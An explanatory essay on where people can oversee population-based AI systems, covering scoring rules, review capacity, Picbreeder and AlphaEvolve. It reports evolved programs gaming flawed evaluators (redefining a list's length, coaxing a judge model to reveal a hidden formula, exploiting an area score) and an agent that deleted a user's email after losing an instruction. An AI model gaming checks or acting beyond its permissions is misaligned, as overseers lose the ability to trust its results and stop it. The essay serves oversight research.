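# Where humans can control population-based AI systems, and which controls survive growth in output

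## Where people can intervene in a population of AI variants

A population-based AI system produces many versions of something, scores them, keeps some and builds new versions from those. The versions, or variants, may be computer programs, AI agents, trained neural networks or images. The approach comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that borrows mutation and selection from biology. It has spread since large language models became able to write the mutations. A model reads a program, reasons about how it works and proposes an edit. People see only a fraction of what such a system makes, but they can still influence it at a few places, which differ a good deal in how much human time they take.

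### The loop

Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, find the same four stages in every existing system that evolves programs with a language model. The system keeps an archive of earlier variants and their scores. It picks one or more variants as parents, usually favouring the high scorers. A language model then edits one parent (a mutation) or combines several (a crossover). Finally, an evaluator runs the new program, scores it by a selection criterion (the rule for what counts as better) and adds it to the archive. The loop repeats until it reaches a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of programs, and Liang and colleagues observe that it runs without people in all these systems.

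In an invented example, a delivery firm wants a program that plans a van's route through fifty addresses. The evaluator measures the length of each planned route, and shorter is better. The firm starts with four programs, and after each generation the two best in the archive become parents.

| Program | Generation | Parents | Round (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | none | 120 |
| P2 | 1 | none | 104 |
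| P3 | 1 | none | 131 |
| P4 | 1 | none | crashed |
| P5 | 2 | P2 | 97 |
| P6 | 2 | P2 | 109 |
| P7 | 2 | P1 | 93 |
| P8 | 3 | P7 | 95 |
| P9 | 3 | P5 | 90 |
| P10 | 3 | P5 and P7 | 84 |

The best round has shrunk from 104 km to 84 km. The lineage of P10, meaning its chain of ancestors and the change at each step, runs back through P5 and P7 to P2 and P1. Suppose P7 was only 93 km long because it left out two remote addresses. The evaluator measures only length, so P7 ranked first and became a parent. P8 and P10 then inherited the omission, so the winner of the search doesn't reach every address.

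Real runs are far larger. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, took about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

### Populations and collectives

The ten programs are an evolving population because each new member starts from an older one and inherits its changes. In a collective of agents that run in parallel, no member is a modified descendant of another, though the collective can look similar from outside and its members may divide the work and exchange messages.

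In September 2026 OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 concurrent agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The search took about 88 hours, and the system spent another 17 writing the solution out formally and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this with evolution, because the agents shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. The comparison fits the ideas better than the agents, since on that account the agents shared findings and not altered code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, agents rewrite their own code and the changed versions become parents in turn.

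In a population, a fault passes from a variant to its descendants, so people can use the family tree to trace it. If P7 is bad, they need to check P8 and P10. In a collective, faults spread through communication, so shutting down the agent that made a mistake doesn't remove the mistake from every agent that has read it. Finding those agents means going through message logs.

### Five leverage points

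In systems analysis, a "leverage point" is a place in a complex system where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything" (Meadows, *Leverage Points*). The loop has five places where a human decision changes what the population later produces.

At the evaluation stage, people set the selection criterion. Someone decides once what counts as better, and the evaluator applies that rule to ten programs or ten million with no further human work. The necessary knowledge is harder to come by, because whoever writes the rule has to foresee how a program could score well without delivering what the firm wants. In this case, they have to foresee that a short round may be incomplete.

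Lo and Zhao have a mathematical model of what happens when that foresight fails. It represents an agent's behaviour as a number between 0 and 1. In each generation the agent makes *n* variants, and each moves towards the evaluator's target by a random fraction of the gap, up to ρ. The evaluator keeps the closest variant, and learning then closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap. One generation multiplies the gap by (1 − λ)(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of *n* random draws between 0 and 1. More variants mean a larger U, so the gap closes faster. In simulations with a correct target, removing 99% of the initial shortfall took 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty.

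Then they replace the correct target *p* with a wrong one, *q*. The long-run speed stays exactly the same, and extra variants still raise it, but the true shortfall no longer goes to zero. It settles at

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} > 0.$$

With a right answer of 0.6 and a target of 0.5, that comes to about 0.02, whether the agent makes one variant per generation or ten thousand. The population recovers in the model because a lineage with the right behaviour exists from the start and slowly outbreeds the other. Recovery is slowest when the target is only slightly wrong. A search whose only feedback comes from the evaluator lacks that correction. The model has only two possible actions, so its numbers do not carry over to real systems, but it is plausible that in those systems too, a fixed human effort at the start leads to either a good search or a fast approach to the wrong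 target.

Some systems have no score. In *Genesis* (2026), simulated agents survive if they meet fixed physical constraints. One of these is a metabolic cost that includes a term of 0.005 times the genome length to the power 1.5, so doubling the genome multiplies that term by about 2.8. People still influence which agents survive, but they do it by choosing the constraints, including the exponent of 1.5, rather than by defining what a good agent is.

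People can also intervene through computing power, by deciding how many variants to make, for how many generations, and which lineages get the machines. To decide well, they need to know how much one more variant would help and what it would cost. In Lo and Zhao's model, the total cost of reaching a goal falls and then rises as the number of variants grows. With one set of prices, the cheapest number is nine variants per generation when a single variant can close the whole gap to the goal, and three when it can close at most a fifth of it. An agent that maximises speed alone has no such optimum, because every extra variant helps a little. It makes as many as its resources permit, so any limit has to come from outside. A cap on the total takes one decision at any population size, while dividing the budget among lineages by hand takes more decisions as the lineages multiply.

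People can also inspect the archive and bar particular variants from becoming parents. To do this, they have to read the programs to learn what each one does and where that behavior came from, and the amount of reading grows with the archive. Liang and colleagues watched eight engineers and graduate students explore a run of only 50 programs in an existing interface. The participants complained of too much information and still could not tell which strategies the programs used. EvoMaestro, the tool that came out of those interviews, adds summaries, filters and a flag on any program that beats its parent's score by at least 15%. In the delivery example, it would flag only P7, which scores 22.5% better than P1 and happens to be the faulty program. If the omission had been in P5, which is only 7% better than its parent, the tool would not have flagged it. Twelve test users found EvoMaestro easier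 to understand than the older interface, but their runs had 50 programs and the largest demonstration had about 200. Liang and colleagues do not regard that as evidence that the tool would work for thousands.

More directly, a person can select the parents or dictate the next change. When people pick all the parents by looking at the variants, the method is called interactive evolution. One example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys the field. The person choosing needs only a preference or, in technical work, enough knowledge to compare candidates. But the effort grows with the number of variants shown, and people tire. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, users picked a favourite only every few generations, from a small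 subset of a large population. This cut the number of human evaluations tenfold compared with a standard setup, but it also means that nobody looks at most of the variants.

Relying on a human to choose what to keep predates language models. EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user to interpret its output and prune bad rules, according to Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They treat this reliance as a limitation, and describe the goal of current self-improving agents as controllable adaptation with minimal or no human input. But the reliance also gave EURISKO's user a way to control the program.

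The EvoMaestro demonstration gives some idea of how long choosing by hand takes today. One expert spent about 16 hours over seven days on a run of some 200 programs that planned network traffic, or a little under five minutes per program. After the first 92 programs, the expert noticed that the best ones used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and told the language model to keep searching until the limit. The score went from 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the earlier 44,000-point program with another from the archive gave 45,000, and the run ended at 45,800. The demonstration shows that a person can redirect a search midway, but the expert was a co-author, and the search might have reached the same score anyway, since there was no parallel run without interventions.

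People can stop the whole loop with one order, whether it runs ten variants or ten thousand, provided that the order reaches every running copy. This can fail even with a single agent. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that acts on a user's behalf, that lost an instruction to ask before acting when it compressed its working memory. It began deleting the user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. Giving the order may take the same effort at any scale, but the person who gives it must first learn through inspection that something has gone wrong, and inspection takes more effort as output grows. Lo and Zhao want people to keep the power to halt self-improvement, and to slow or suspend it when improvements arrive faster than anyone can assess their safety.

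### Open-endedness and the observer who stops reading

Numbers are one difficulty for oversight. Another is that later variants may be stranger than earlier ones, and here a definition helps. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts and an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions. The first is novelty:

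$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: hold the observer's knowledge fixed at any moment, take any later artifact, and a still later one exists that the observer predicts worse. The second is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The more of the sequence an observer has seen, the better they can predict any given later artifact. A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because the viewer has nothing more to learn after learning the statistics of the noise. If the television instead jumps between unrelated channels, it fails the second, because having seen past channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

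The novelty condition matters for control because a reviewer who studies the output up to some date, approves it and stops reading is an observer with fixed knowledge. Such a reviewer will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict than the earlier ones. Sheth and colleagues point out that an artifact may pass a safety check at time t because its estimated harm is below a threshold, while a later one, judged with the same knowledge, is above it. Novelty alone does not prove that this will happen, since an unpredictable program can be harmless, and the definition does not specify how fast the errors grow. But novelty does remove the usual reason for trusting an old approval, which is that future outputs will resemble the ones already checked.

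Learnability helps only observers who can keep up with the system. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go. At some point in its training, an average player can no longer learn anything from its moves, though an expert still can. For the average player, the system is then opaque and no longer open-ended. Hughes and colleagues conclude that informed oversight requires people to understand, at least in part, what the new artifacts mean, and that a system worth building must help its observers keep up and alert them to unexpected results. Oversight therefore depends on review capacity, the number of outputs that the available people can examine properly in a given time. Sheth and colleagues suggest extending this capacity with layers of review, in which lightweight automatic monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases upward, or reducing the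 load by limiting how much more complex each artifact may be than the last.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and calling an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. This seems the better definition of progress, but the older one is more useful for oversight because it includes the observer.

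Not every population is open-ended in either sense. The delivery programs will stop producing surprises once they find the shortest round, though a million of them would still be too many to read. The difficulties of surprise and volume can therefore arise separately, and a control may cope with one but fail on the other. Three questions help to assess a control in any particular system: how did it change what the population went on to produce, how much human effort did it take per variant, and what happens to it when output grows a hundredfold?

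## Picbreeder: people choose every parent

Visitors to the Picbreeder website bred pictures much as people breed dogs, with no written rule for what made a picture good. A visitor clicked on the images they liked from a screenful, and the site made the next screen from those. No image had offspring unless a person picked it, so this is an unusually pure case of choosing by hand. In *Picbreeder* (2011), Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe how they built the site at the University of Central Florida and what happened in its first three years.

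### How users bred a picture

Each picture comes from its own small neural network. The network takes the position of one pixel (two coordinates and the distance from the centre) and returns that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it once for every pixel draws the whole picture. The network is made of simple mathematical functions that feed into one another. A sine wave repeats, so it can produce stripes or rows of windows. A bell curve is symmetric, which helps to draw the matching halves of a face. The networks start tiny and grow over the generations, because mutations sometimes add new functions as well as changing the strength of the connections.

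A user who started from scratch saw 15 random images, selected one to 14 as parents, and pressed "Evolve". The site mutated the parents, crossing them if there were several, and showed 15 offspring. Users could also set the size of the mutations, restrict them to colour or structure, go back a generation, or ask for new offspring. Once satisfied, they published one image. Anyone else could then continue from a copy of its network, which the site called branching, while the original stayed unchanged in the archive.

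Branching avoided the delays of earlier group projects. In the Living Image Project, visitors voted on a shared population, and each new generation needed 300 votes. The project produced 25 generations in 14 months. On Picbreeder, one person decided each generation alone, and two people who disagreed made separate branches.

Picbreeder opened in August 2007. Three years later it had over 7,500 published images, the product of more than 155,000 selections, and slightly over 500 registered users. About 88% of the images branched from another image. The average image had gone through 20 generations in its own session and 151 in total, counting the sessions of its ancestors. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users. But the taste of a few enthusiasts largely guided this population. In the first three years, the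 ten most productive users published over half of the top-rated images, and one person published more than 2,500 images.

### A formula takes over the choosing

What did the human choice contribute? Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images from Picbreeder and tried to evolve them again with the same software, but with an automatic score in place of the user. The score compares each candidate with the target image, feature by feature. The features are the brightness of every pixel and the change in brightness between neighbours. If *c* is a feature of the candidate and *t* the same feature of the target, then

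$$\text{error} = \text{average of } \left(1 - e^{-5|c-t|}\right), \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \text{error}^2.$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted anything above 0.75 as a success. They gave the automatic search far more resources than any user had: 150 images per generation instead of 15, up to 30,000 generations, and 20 attempts at each target.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
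|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The search for the skull went wrong because a score that rewards resemblance to a skull discards the images that led to it. Its ancestors on Picbreeder look like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and users kept each one because it was appealing at the time. Woolley and Stanley point out that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make this worse, because it would penalise the useful ancestors more heavily. Even in the successful runs, the evolved crescents needed about 20 functions and 26 connections on average, while the original had seven of each.

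The comparison between Picbreeder's users and the automatic search is not quite fair, because the search had to reach one particular image while the users could stop anywhere they liked. The users found the skull once, without looking for it, and Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed again from scratch. Novelty search, an automatic method, also has no target and rewards only behaviour unlike what came before. In some deceptive mazes, it found solutions more often than a search that rewarded progress towards the exit, and with simpler networks. Having no fixed goal may therefore matter more than having a person make the selections.

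The experiment also shows that users could choose the parents of each new generation but could not make the system produce a particular picture. People who came to Picbreeder with a specific picture in mind often found it frustrating.

### The same picture with a different inside

Gradient descent, an automatic method that isn't evolutionary, can copy the skull. It is the standard way to train neural networks, and it repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) to reduce the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) first rearranged the Picbreeder skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layers random weights and used gradient descent to train this new network to draw the skull. Its picture looks identical to the original.

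The two networks differ internally. Each neuron responds to every pixel position, so its activity also forms a picture, which let Kumar and colleagues compare the networks neuron by neuron. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and distinct neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves of the face have little in common until the final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing any one weight in the copy only distorts the face. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. They call the orderly structure in the Picbreeder networks a "unified factored representation" and the disordered structure in the copies a "fractured entangled representation".

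If this holds more widely, human selection produces variants that people can adjust more easily afterwards. Lehman and Stanley (2026) found a related advantage in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They retrained the networks on one region of the picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, towards an altered version and then back to the original, for 30 cycles. The Picbreeder networks kept the rest of the picture mostly intact, while the conventionally trained ones gradually corrupted it. But the Picbreeder network also deteriorated badly when the alteration was an X painted on one side of the skull, which doesn't fit the way the network builds a face.

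It is uncertain how much credit the users deserve for this. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, while the trained copies did not, and Kumar and colleagues say it is not well understood how much this difference matters. The bloated crescents suggest that growth alone is not enough, since those networks grew in the same way. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) obtained more regular networks without human selection. During training, they added a second network that rewards the first for internal patterns that are easy to compress. Human selection is therefore probably not the only way to get a tidy network.

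The evidence is also narrow. Kumar and colleagues examined three small networks that each draw one picture, and they extend their findings to large language models partly by analogy. Stanley, who helped build Picbreeder, is an author of all these studies.

### Two seconds per variant

People tire of choosing, so a normal session of interactive evolution lasts only 10 to 20 generations, according to Takagi's survey. Secretan and colleagues use that range as the limit for one person. Of the 763 images in Picbreeder's top-rated category, fewer than 2% had evolved within 20 generations. Nearly all of them therefore took more generations than one person could complete in a session, and they existed only because users built on images that others had evolved.

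To see how choosing every parent by hand would scale to larger populations, suppose a user spends 30 seconds on each screen of 15 images. At two seconds per image, the user would review 1,800 variants an hour. A session of 20 generations would cover 300 variants in ten minutes. The full ancestry of an average published image, about 2,270 variants over roughly ten sessions, would take about an hour and a quarter of human attention.

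By comparison, a single automatic run by Woolley and Stanley makes 4.5 million variants, at 150 images per generation for 30,000 generations. A person working through them at 1,800 an hour would need 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Branching divides the work among more people, but each variant still takes two seconds, so the total hours grow in proportion to the number of variants.

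Picbreeder never built up a backlog, because it did not produce the next generation until a user chose the parents. In that sense, the control can't fail as computers get faster, but the system falls further below the speed it could reach. A developer who wants that speed may stop requiring a person to choose.

Two seconds is also an unusually short time to judge a variant. A picture can be judged at a glance, and a Picbreeder image shows all of the network's behaviour, because it displays the response to every possible input. The expert in the EvoMaestro demonstration spent nearly five minutes on each program, a pace that would cut 1,800 variants an hour to about 12.

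### Stretching human taste

One way to save effort is to have people judge a sample and train a model to imitate their judgments. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) applies this to quality-diversity search, which collects many good solutions that differ from one another. A programmer normally has to define in advance what counts as different, but here a model learns it from human judgments. The search works better when the model more accurately predicts judgments it did not see in training, so developers can use that accuracy to tell whether they have collected enough judgments. In one set of experiments, an existing preference model called DreamSim supplied the judgments instead of people, and the method still worked. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) takes a similar approach, and its final solutions were more diverse by human standards than those found with diversity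 measures learned without human feedback.

People in these systems still decide what counts as a meaningful difference, but only for the sample they judge. They don't choose the parents, and they may never see most of the variants. The human work no longer grows with the output, so 10,000 judgments amount to one per variant in a population of 10,000, but one per hundred variants in a population of a million. In an open-ended search, the learned measure may become less accurate as new variants differ from those people judged, unless people keep adding judgments.

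Another approach uses a general-purpose model to judge what is interesting, without collecting human judgments for the task. "Interesting" is hard to put into a formula, but a model trained on huge amounts of human writing has presumably picked up some of what people mean by it. *OMNI* (2023) uses such a model to steer an AI agent towards tasks that are worth learning as well as learnable. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model also writes the tasks, as computer code. In a separate step, a model judges whether each new task is interestingly new compared with a set number of the most similar tasks in the archive. This step relies on models often recognising a good solution more easily than they can produce one. Bradley and colleagues' *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) likewise uses a language model to judge which variants are meaningfully different.

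Here, people control only the choice of model and the wording of the question. For *OMNI-EPIC*, people had to choose which qualities to ask about, such as novelty, surprise and worth. This work takes a few hours, however many tasks the system generates. It gives people much weaker control than clicking on parents, because they have to trust that the model understands "worthwhile" as they do.

### Models in the users' chairs

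Picbreeder makes it possible to compare such a substitute with the people it replaces. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site with vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, in place of its users. In each session, a model looked at 100 images from the archive and either branched from one or started afresh. It then chose parents for 20 generations and published one image with a title. A run had 2,000 sessions and so about 600,000 images on screen. People spending 30 seconds on each screen would have needed about 330 hours.

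The models produced a less varied archive than people did. On a measure of visual variety, the human archive scored 0.681, while the standard model set-up scored 0.614, about the same as a baseline that made every choice at random (0.612). The models kept branching from the same few images and filled the archive with near-copies, including dozens of fox-like and fishbone-like shapes. When the models could see more of their own earlier choices, some runs produced many almost photographic images of soda cans viewed from above.

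Earle and colleagues then used short written descriptions to give the models up to 1,000 different personalities. This raised visual variety to 0.665. They also measured the variety of captions that another model wrote for the images, which scored 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730. Yet between 10% and 20% of the images in these archives were noisy, mostly grey patterns that depicted nothing. Earle and colleagues suspect that these images work like adversarial attacks, which are inputs that cause a model to detect something that isn't there. They found the problem by looking at the pictures, since the caption score alone suggested that the models' archives were more varied than the human one.

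In one variation, the models decided only which published image to continue and how to rate the archive, and chance picked the parents within each session. If people could steer a population this way, they would make one choice per 20 generations instead of 20. A few recognisable forms appeared, but the models' choices had little effect on the score for depicting familiar objects, which was 0.082, against 0.080 for pure chance and 0.087 when the models chose every parent.

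Most of these runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model. A stronger model may choose better, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro in the same set-up and fixated more on perfecting particular images.

### Control and creativity

Control and creativity are in tension in any open-ended search. People want the search to find things they would not have thought of, but they cannot write rules against those things in advance. Confining the search to outcomes they understand makes it safer but also removes some of the discoveries that made it worth running.

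Picbreeder supports this for one kind of control, which is fixing the outcome in advance. When Woolley and Stanley did that, the skull and the butterfly never appeared. Users of the site also had control at every step, but the results still surprised them. They could have both control and surprise because they judged each image after it appeared and didn't need to predict it. Creativity therefore seems to be in tension with control in advance. Control after the fact is compatible with creativity, but it takes human time for every variant, and attempts to save that time bring back a judgment fixed beforehand, in a trained preference model or a prompt.

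Judging variants after they are produced also depends on being able to inspect them safely. A bad picture does no harm while the user decides. But the only way to see what a variant of an AI agent does may be to run it, and it may do damage before anyone can reject it.

Picbreeder's users also could not end a lineage. The site kept every published image, so a single visitor could revive a line that everyone else had ignored. For pictures, this did little harm and helped discovery, since most of the top-rated images did not have top-rated parents. It would be a bad rule for variants that could do harm, because one careless person could breed from a variant that everyone else had deliberately avoided.

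## AlphaEvolve: people write the scoring rule

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. Unlike Picbreeder's visitors, its users specify at the start what makes a program good, and they don't choose which programs become parents. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a division of labour in which people define what the system should achieve and the system works out how.

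### How the loop runs

The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts the system may rewrite. The user also writes an evaluation function that returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

AlphaEvolve then runs the usual loop of picking parents, editing them and scoring the results. The prompt for each edit contains the parent, a few earlier programs as inspiration, and their scores. The language model replies with lines to find in the parent and new lines to replace them. The model may be wrong about what its edit does, but this doesn't affect the score, which depends on what happens when the program runs.

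The method suits only tasks that a computer can score, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres and simplified a circuit in one of its chips. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years. Google now sells access to the system, and customers specify the metrics, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

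### A rule for packing circles

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, explains the set-up with a toy problem: place *N* equal circles in a square with sides of length 1, and make them as large as possible without overlaps. A program proposes the centres of the circles. If the centre *c*ᵢ has coordinates (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), the score is

$$r = \min\left(\min_i\{x_i,\ 1-x_i,\ y_i,\ 1-y_i\},\ \ \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\right).$$

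The first part is the shortest distance from any centre to a side of the square. Circles with a larger radius would stick out. The second part is half the distance between the two closest centres, and circles with a larger radius than that would overlap. The score is the smaller of the two, which is the largest radius that fits. With two circles, it works out like this:

| Centres | Shortest distance to a side | Half the distance between centres | Score |
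|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| (0.30, 0.30) and (0.70, 0.70) | 0.300 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| (0.293, 0.293) and (0.707, 0.707) | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.293 |

The last pair is the best possible, to three decimals.

The language model may rewrite only the function that proposes the centres. For example, it can replace a fixed list of coordinates with a random search or with a method that nudges the circles apart. The square, the number of circles, the formula and the tests that reject malformed output stay fixed. Bérczi calls these parts the harness and describes them as "immutable mathematics", because changing them would change the meaning of the experiment.

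Programs return only the circles' centres, and the harness computes the radius from them, so no program can get credit for large circles that overlap. But the rule still relies on its tests for malformed output. If the harness didn't check the number of centres, a program could return a single centre in the middle of the square. With no second circle to overlap, it would score 0.5, far above the true optimum of 0.293.

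Counting the centres, the obvious repair, can also fail. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, one of whom had seen a program define its own kind of list and change what "length" meant for it. If the harness checked the length of such a list, it would get whatever number the program had set. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but a trick like this changes what a line of the function does without changing its text.

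### Sixty-seven problems

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published trial of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, covering 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. One problem is to mark as many points as possible on a 64×64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 points and suspected that 112 was possible, but had not found such a solution after many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after Georgiev and colleagues advised it on the likely symmetry of the answer. They also looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures and found none.

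Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. Suppose it takes three hours and the run produces 5,000 programs, roughly the size of Bérczi's runs. That is about two seconds of human time per program, the same as the estimate per image in Picbreeder, where people choose by hand. With 50,000 programs it would be a fifth of a second, since the preparation stays the same. In the usual set-up of Georgiev and colleagues, each program is itself a search method that gets a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to find the best construction it can. A single program may try millions of constructions, so the human time per construction is much smaller still.

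These few hours require expertise, however. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by a specialist in the problem than by someone else. Small hints also helped, and in one problem it found much better constructions as soon as they told it that a certain size was achievable. The code is less of an obstacle because a language model can write it. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, mathematicians could describe a problem in ordinary words and let an assistant draft the evaluation function. Bérczi also used AI to write harnesses. Such users mostly check a draft of the rule rather than write it themselves.

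Georgiev and colleagues consider the choice of evaluator, which they call the verifier, critical to the quality of the results. A scoring rule can be correct and still give the search too little guidance. One of their problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. A score that counts touching pairs would treat a near miss the same as a wide gap, so they scored the distances between the cylinders instead, and the search went faster. However, a program can earn this kind of partial credit without solving the problem. Bérczi gave partial credit a low weight so that no program could raise its score by moving away from a real solution.

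A more accurate check also takes more computing time, because it runs on every program. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For another, they ran a coarse check during the search and a finer one on the finished results.

Anything the scoring rule leaves out is left to chance, even if the prompt asks for it. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a method that works on square grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve produced programs that were optimal for those sizes. Georgiev and colleagues tested one of them on all sizes, and it performed inconsistently on the rest.

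### High scores from flawed checks

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs scored well through flaws in the set-up without solving the problem. Often the flaw is a gap between the property people care about and the version a computer can check quickly. For instance, if a function has to be positive everywhere, the evaluator may test it at a finite number of points, and the function can dip below zero between them.

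In the first problem of Georgiev and colleagues' project, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated certain areas under curves numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong, which made the score impossibly high. They suggest allowing only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that had worked in similar problems, but they did not test it on this one.

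The difficulty is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories of it. In one, simulated creatures that had to move fast evolved tall bodies that fell over.

One problem in the 2025 trial was to find how few triangles a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by edges) can contain, given its share of all possible edges. Alexander Razborov had already proved the exact answer for very large graphs, so the problem served as a test. Each program returned 100 graphs. The scoring rule plotted each graph as a point on a chart, with its share of edges on the horizontal axis and its share of triangles on the vertical axis. It then joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better.

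The area soon fell below the area under Razborov's curve, a result no real set of graphs can achieve. The curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two real graphs can pass below it. For example, a graph with half of all possible edges can have zero triangles, while one with two thirds of the edges must have at least 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between them, the straight line is at 11.1%, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 11.9%. The search had found programs that placed their graphs where the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

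The repair works because removing edges never creates triangles, and adding edges raises the share of triangles by at most three times as much as the share of edges. Each graph therefore sets a ceiling on the minimum share of triangles at every other share of edges. The ceiling is a flat line to the graph's left and a line with a slope of 3 to its right. The new rule measures the area under the lowest of these ceilings. In the example, the ceiling at the halfway point is 22.2%, which is too high, but more graphs nearby will lower it. Because a ceiling can never fall below the true minimum, no set of graphs can now score better than the true curve. The search converged on Razborov's curve.

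Another repair was less successful. In a guessing game, programs had to identify a hidden formula, and they could pay to ask simple questions of a language model that had been given the formula. Scoring one program took hundreds of questions, so Georgiev and colleagues could afford only a very cheap model. After a while, the highest-scoring programs were those that most quickly got the model to reveal the formula, so the researchers restricted its answers to "yes" and "no". This worked better, but the model often answered wrongly, and the evolved program was less reliable than they had hoped. An evaluator that contains a language model has that model's weaknesses. Similarly, in the rebuilt Picbreeder, grey noise raised a variety score that depended on a model's captions.

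### One error, applied to every variant

A mistake in a scoring rule affects every program in the run, whereas a Picbreeder user with poor judgment affected only their own branches. Programs that exploit the mistake pass the trick on to their descendants, as P7 did with its missing addresses in the delivery example.

The number of variants affects how soon a search finds such a mistake. Suppose that each new program has a small chance *p* of exploiting a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of *N* programs does so is

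$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% in a run of 100 programs, 39% in a run of 5,000 and more than 99% in a run of 50,000. These figures assume the programs are independent. Selection probably raises the odds, because a program that benefits slightly from the flaw is more likely to become a parent, and its offspring may benefit more.

On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that searches with 20 parallel threads beat the best known result much sooner than searches with two, though at a greater total cost. Extra computing power should also speed up the discovery of flaws in the scoring rule, because nothing in the loop separates a genuine high score from a false one, but the experiment did not track such flaws.

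A better language model probably has a similar effect. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve gets better results when a better model writes the edits. Random changes to a program would hardly ever produce a list with a redefined length. A scoring rule that has worked for years with weaker searches may therefore fail with a stronger one.

### Tightening the rule

People can tighten the scoring rule after each failure. This is a good option because they make each repair once and, like the original rule, it applies to every later variant.

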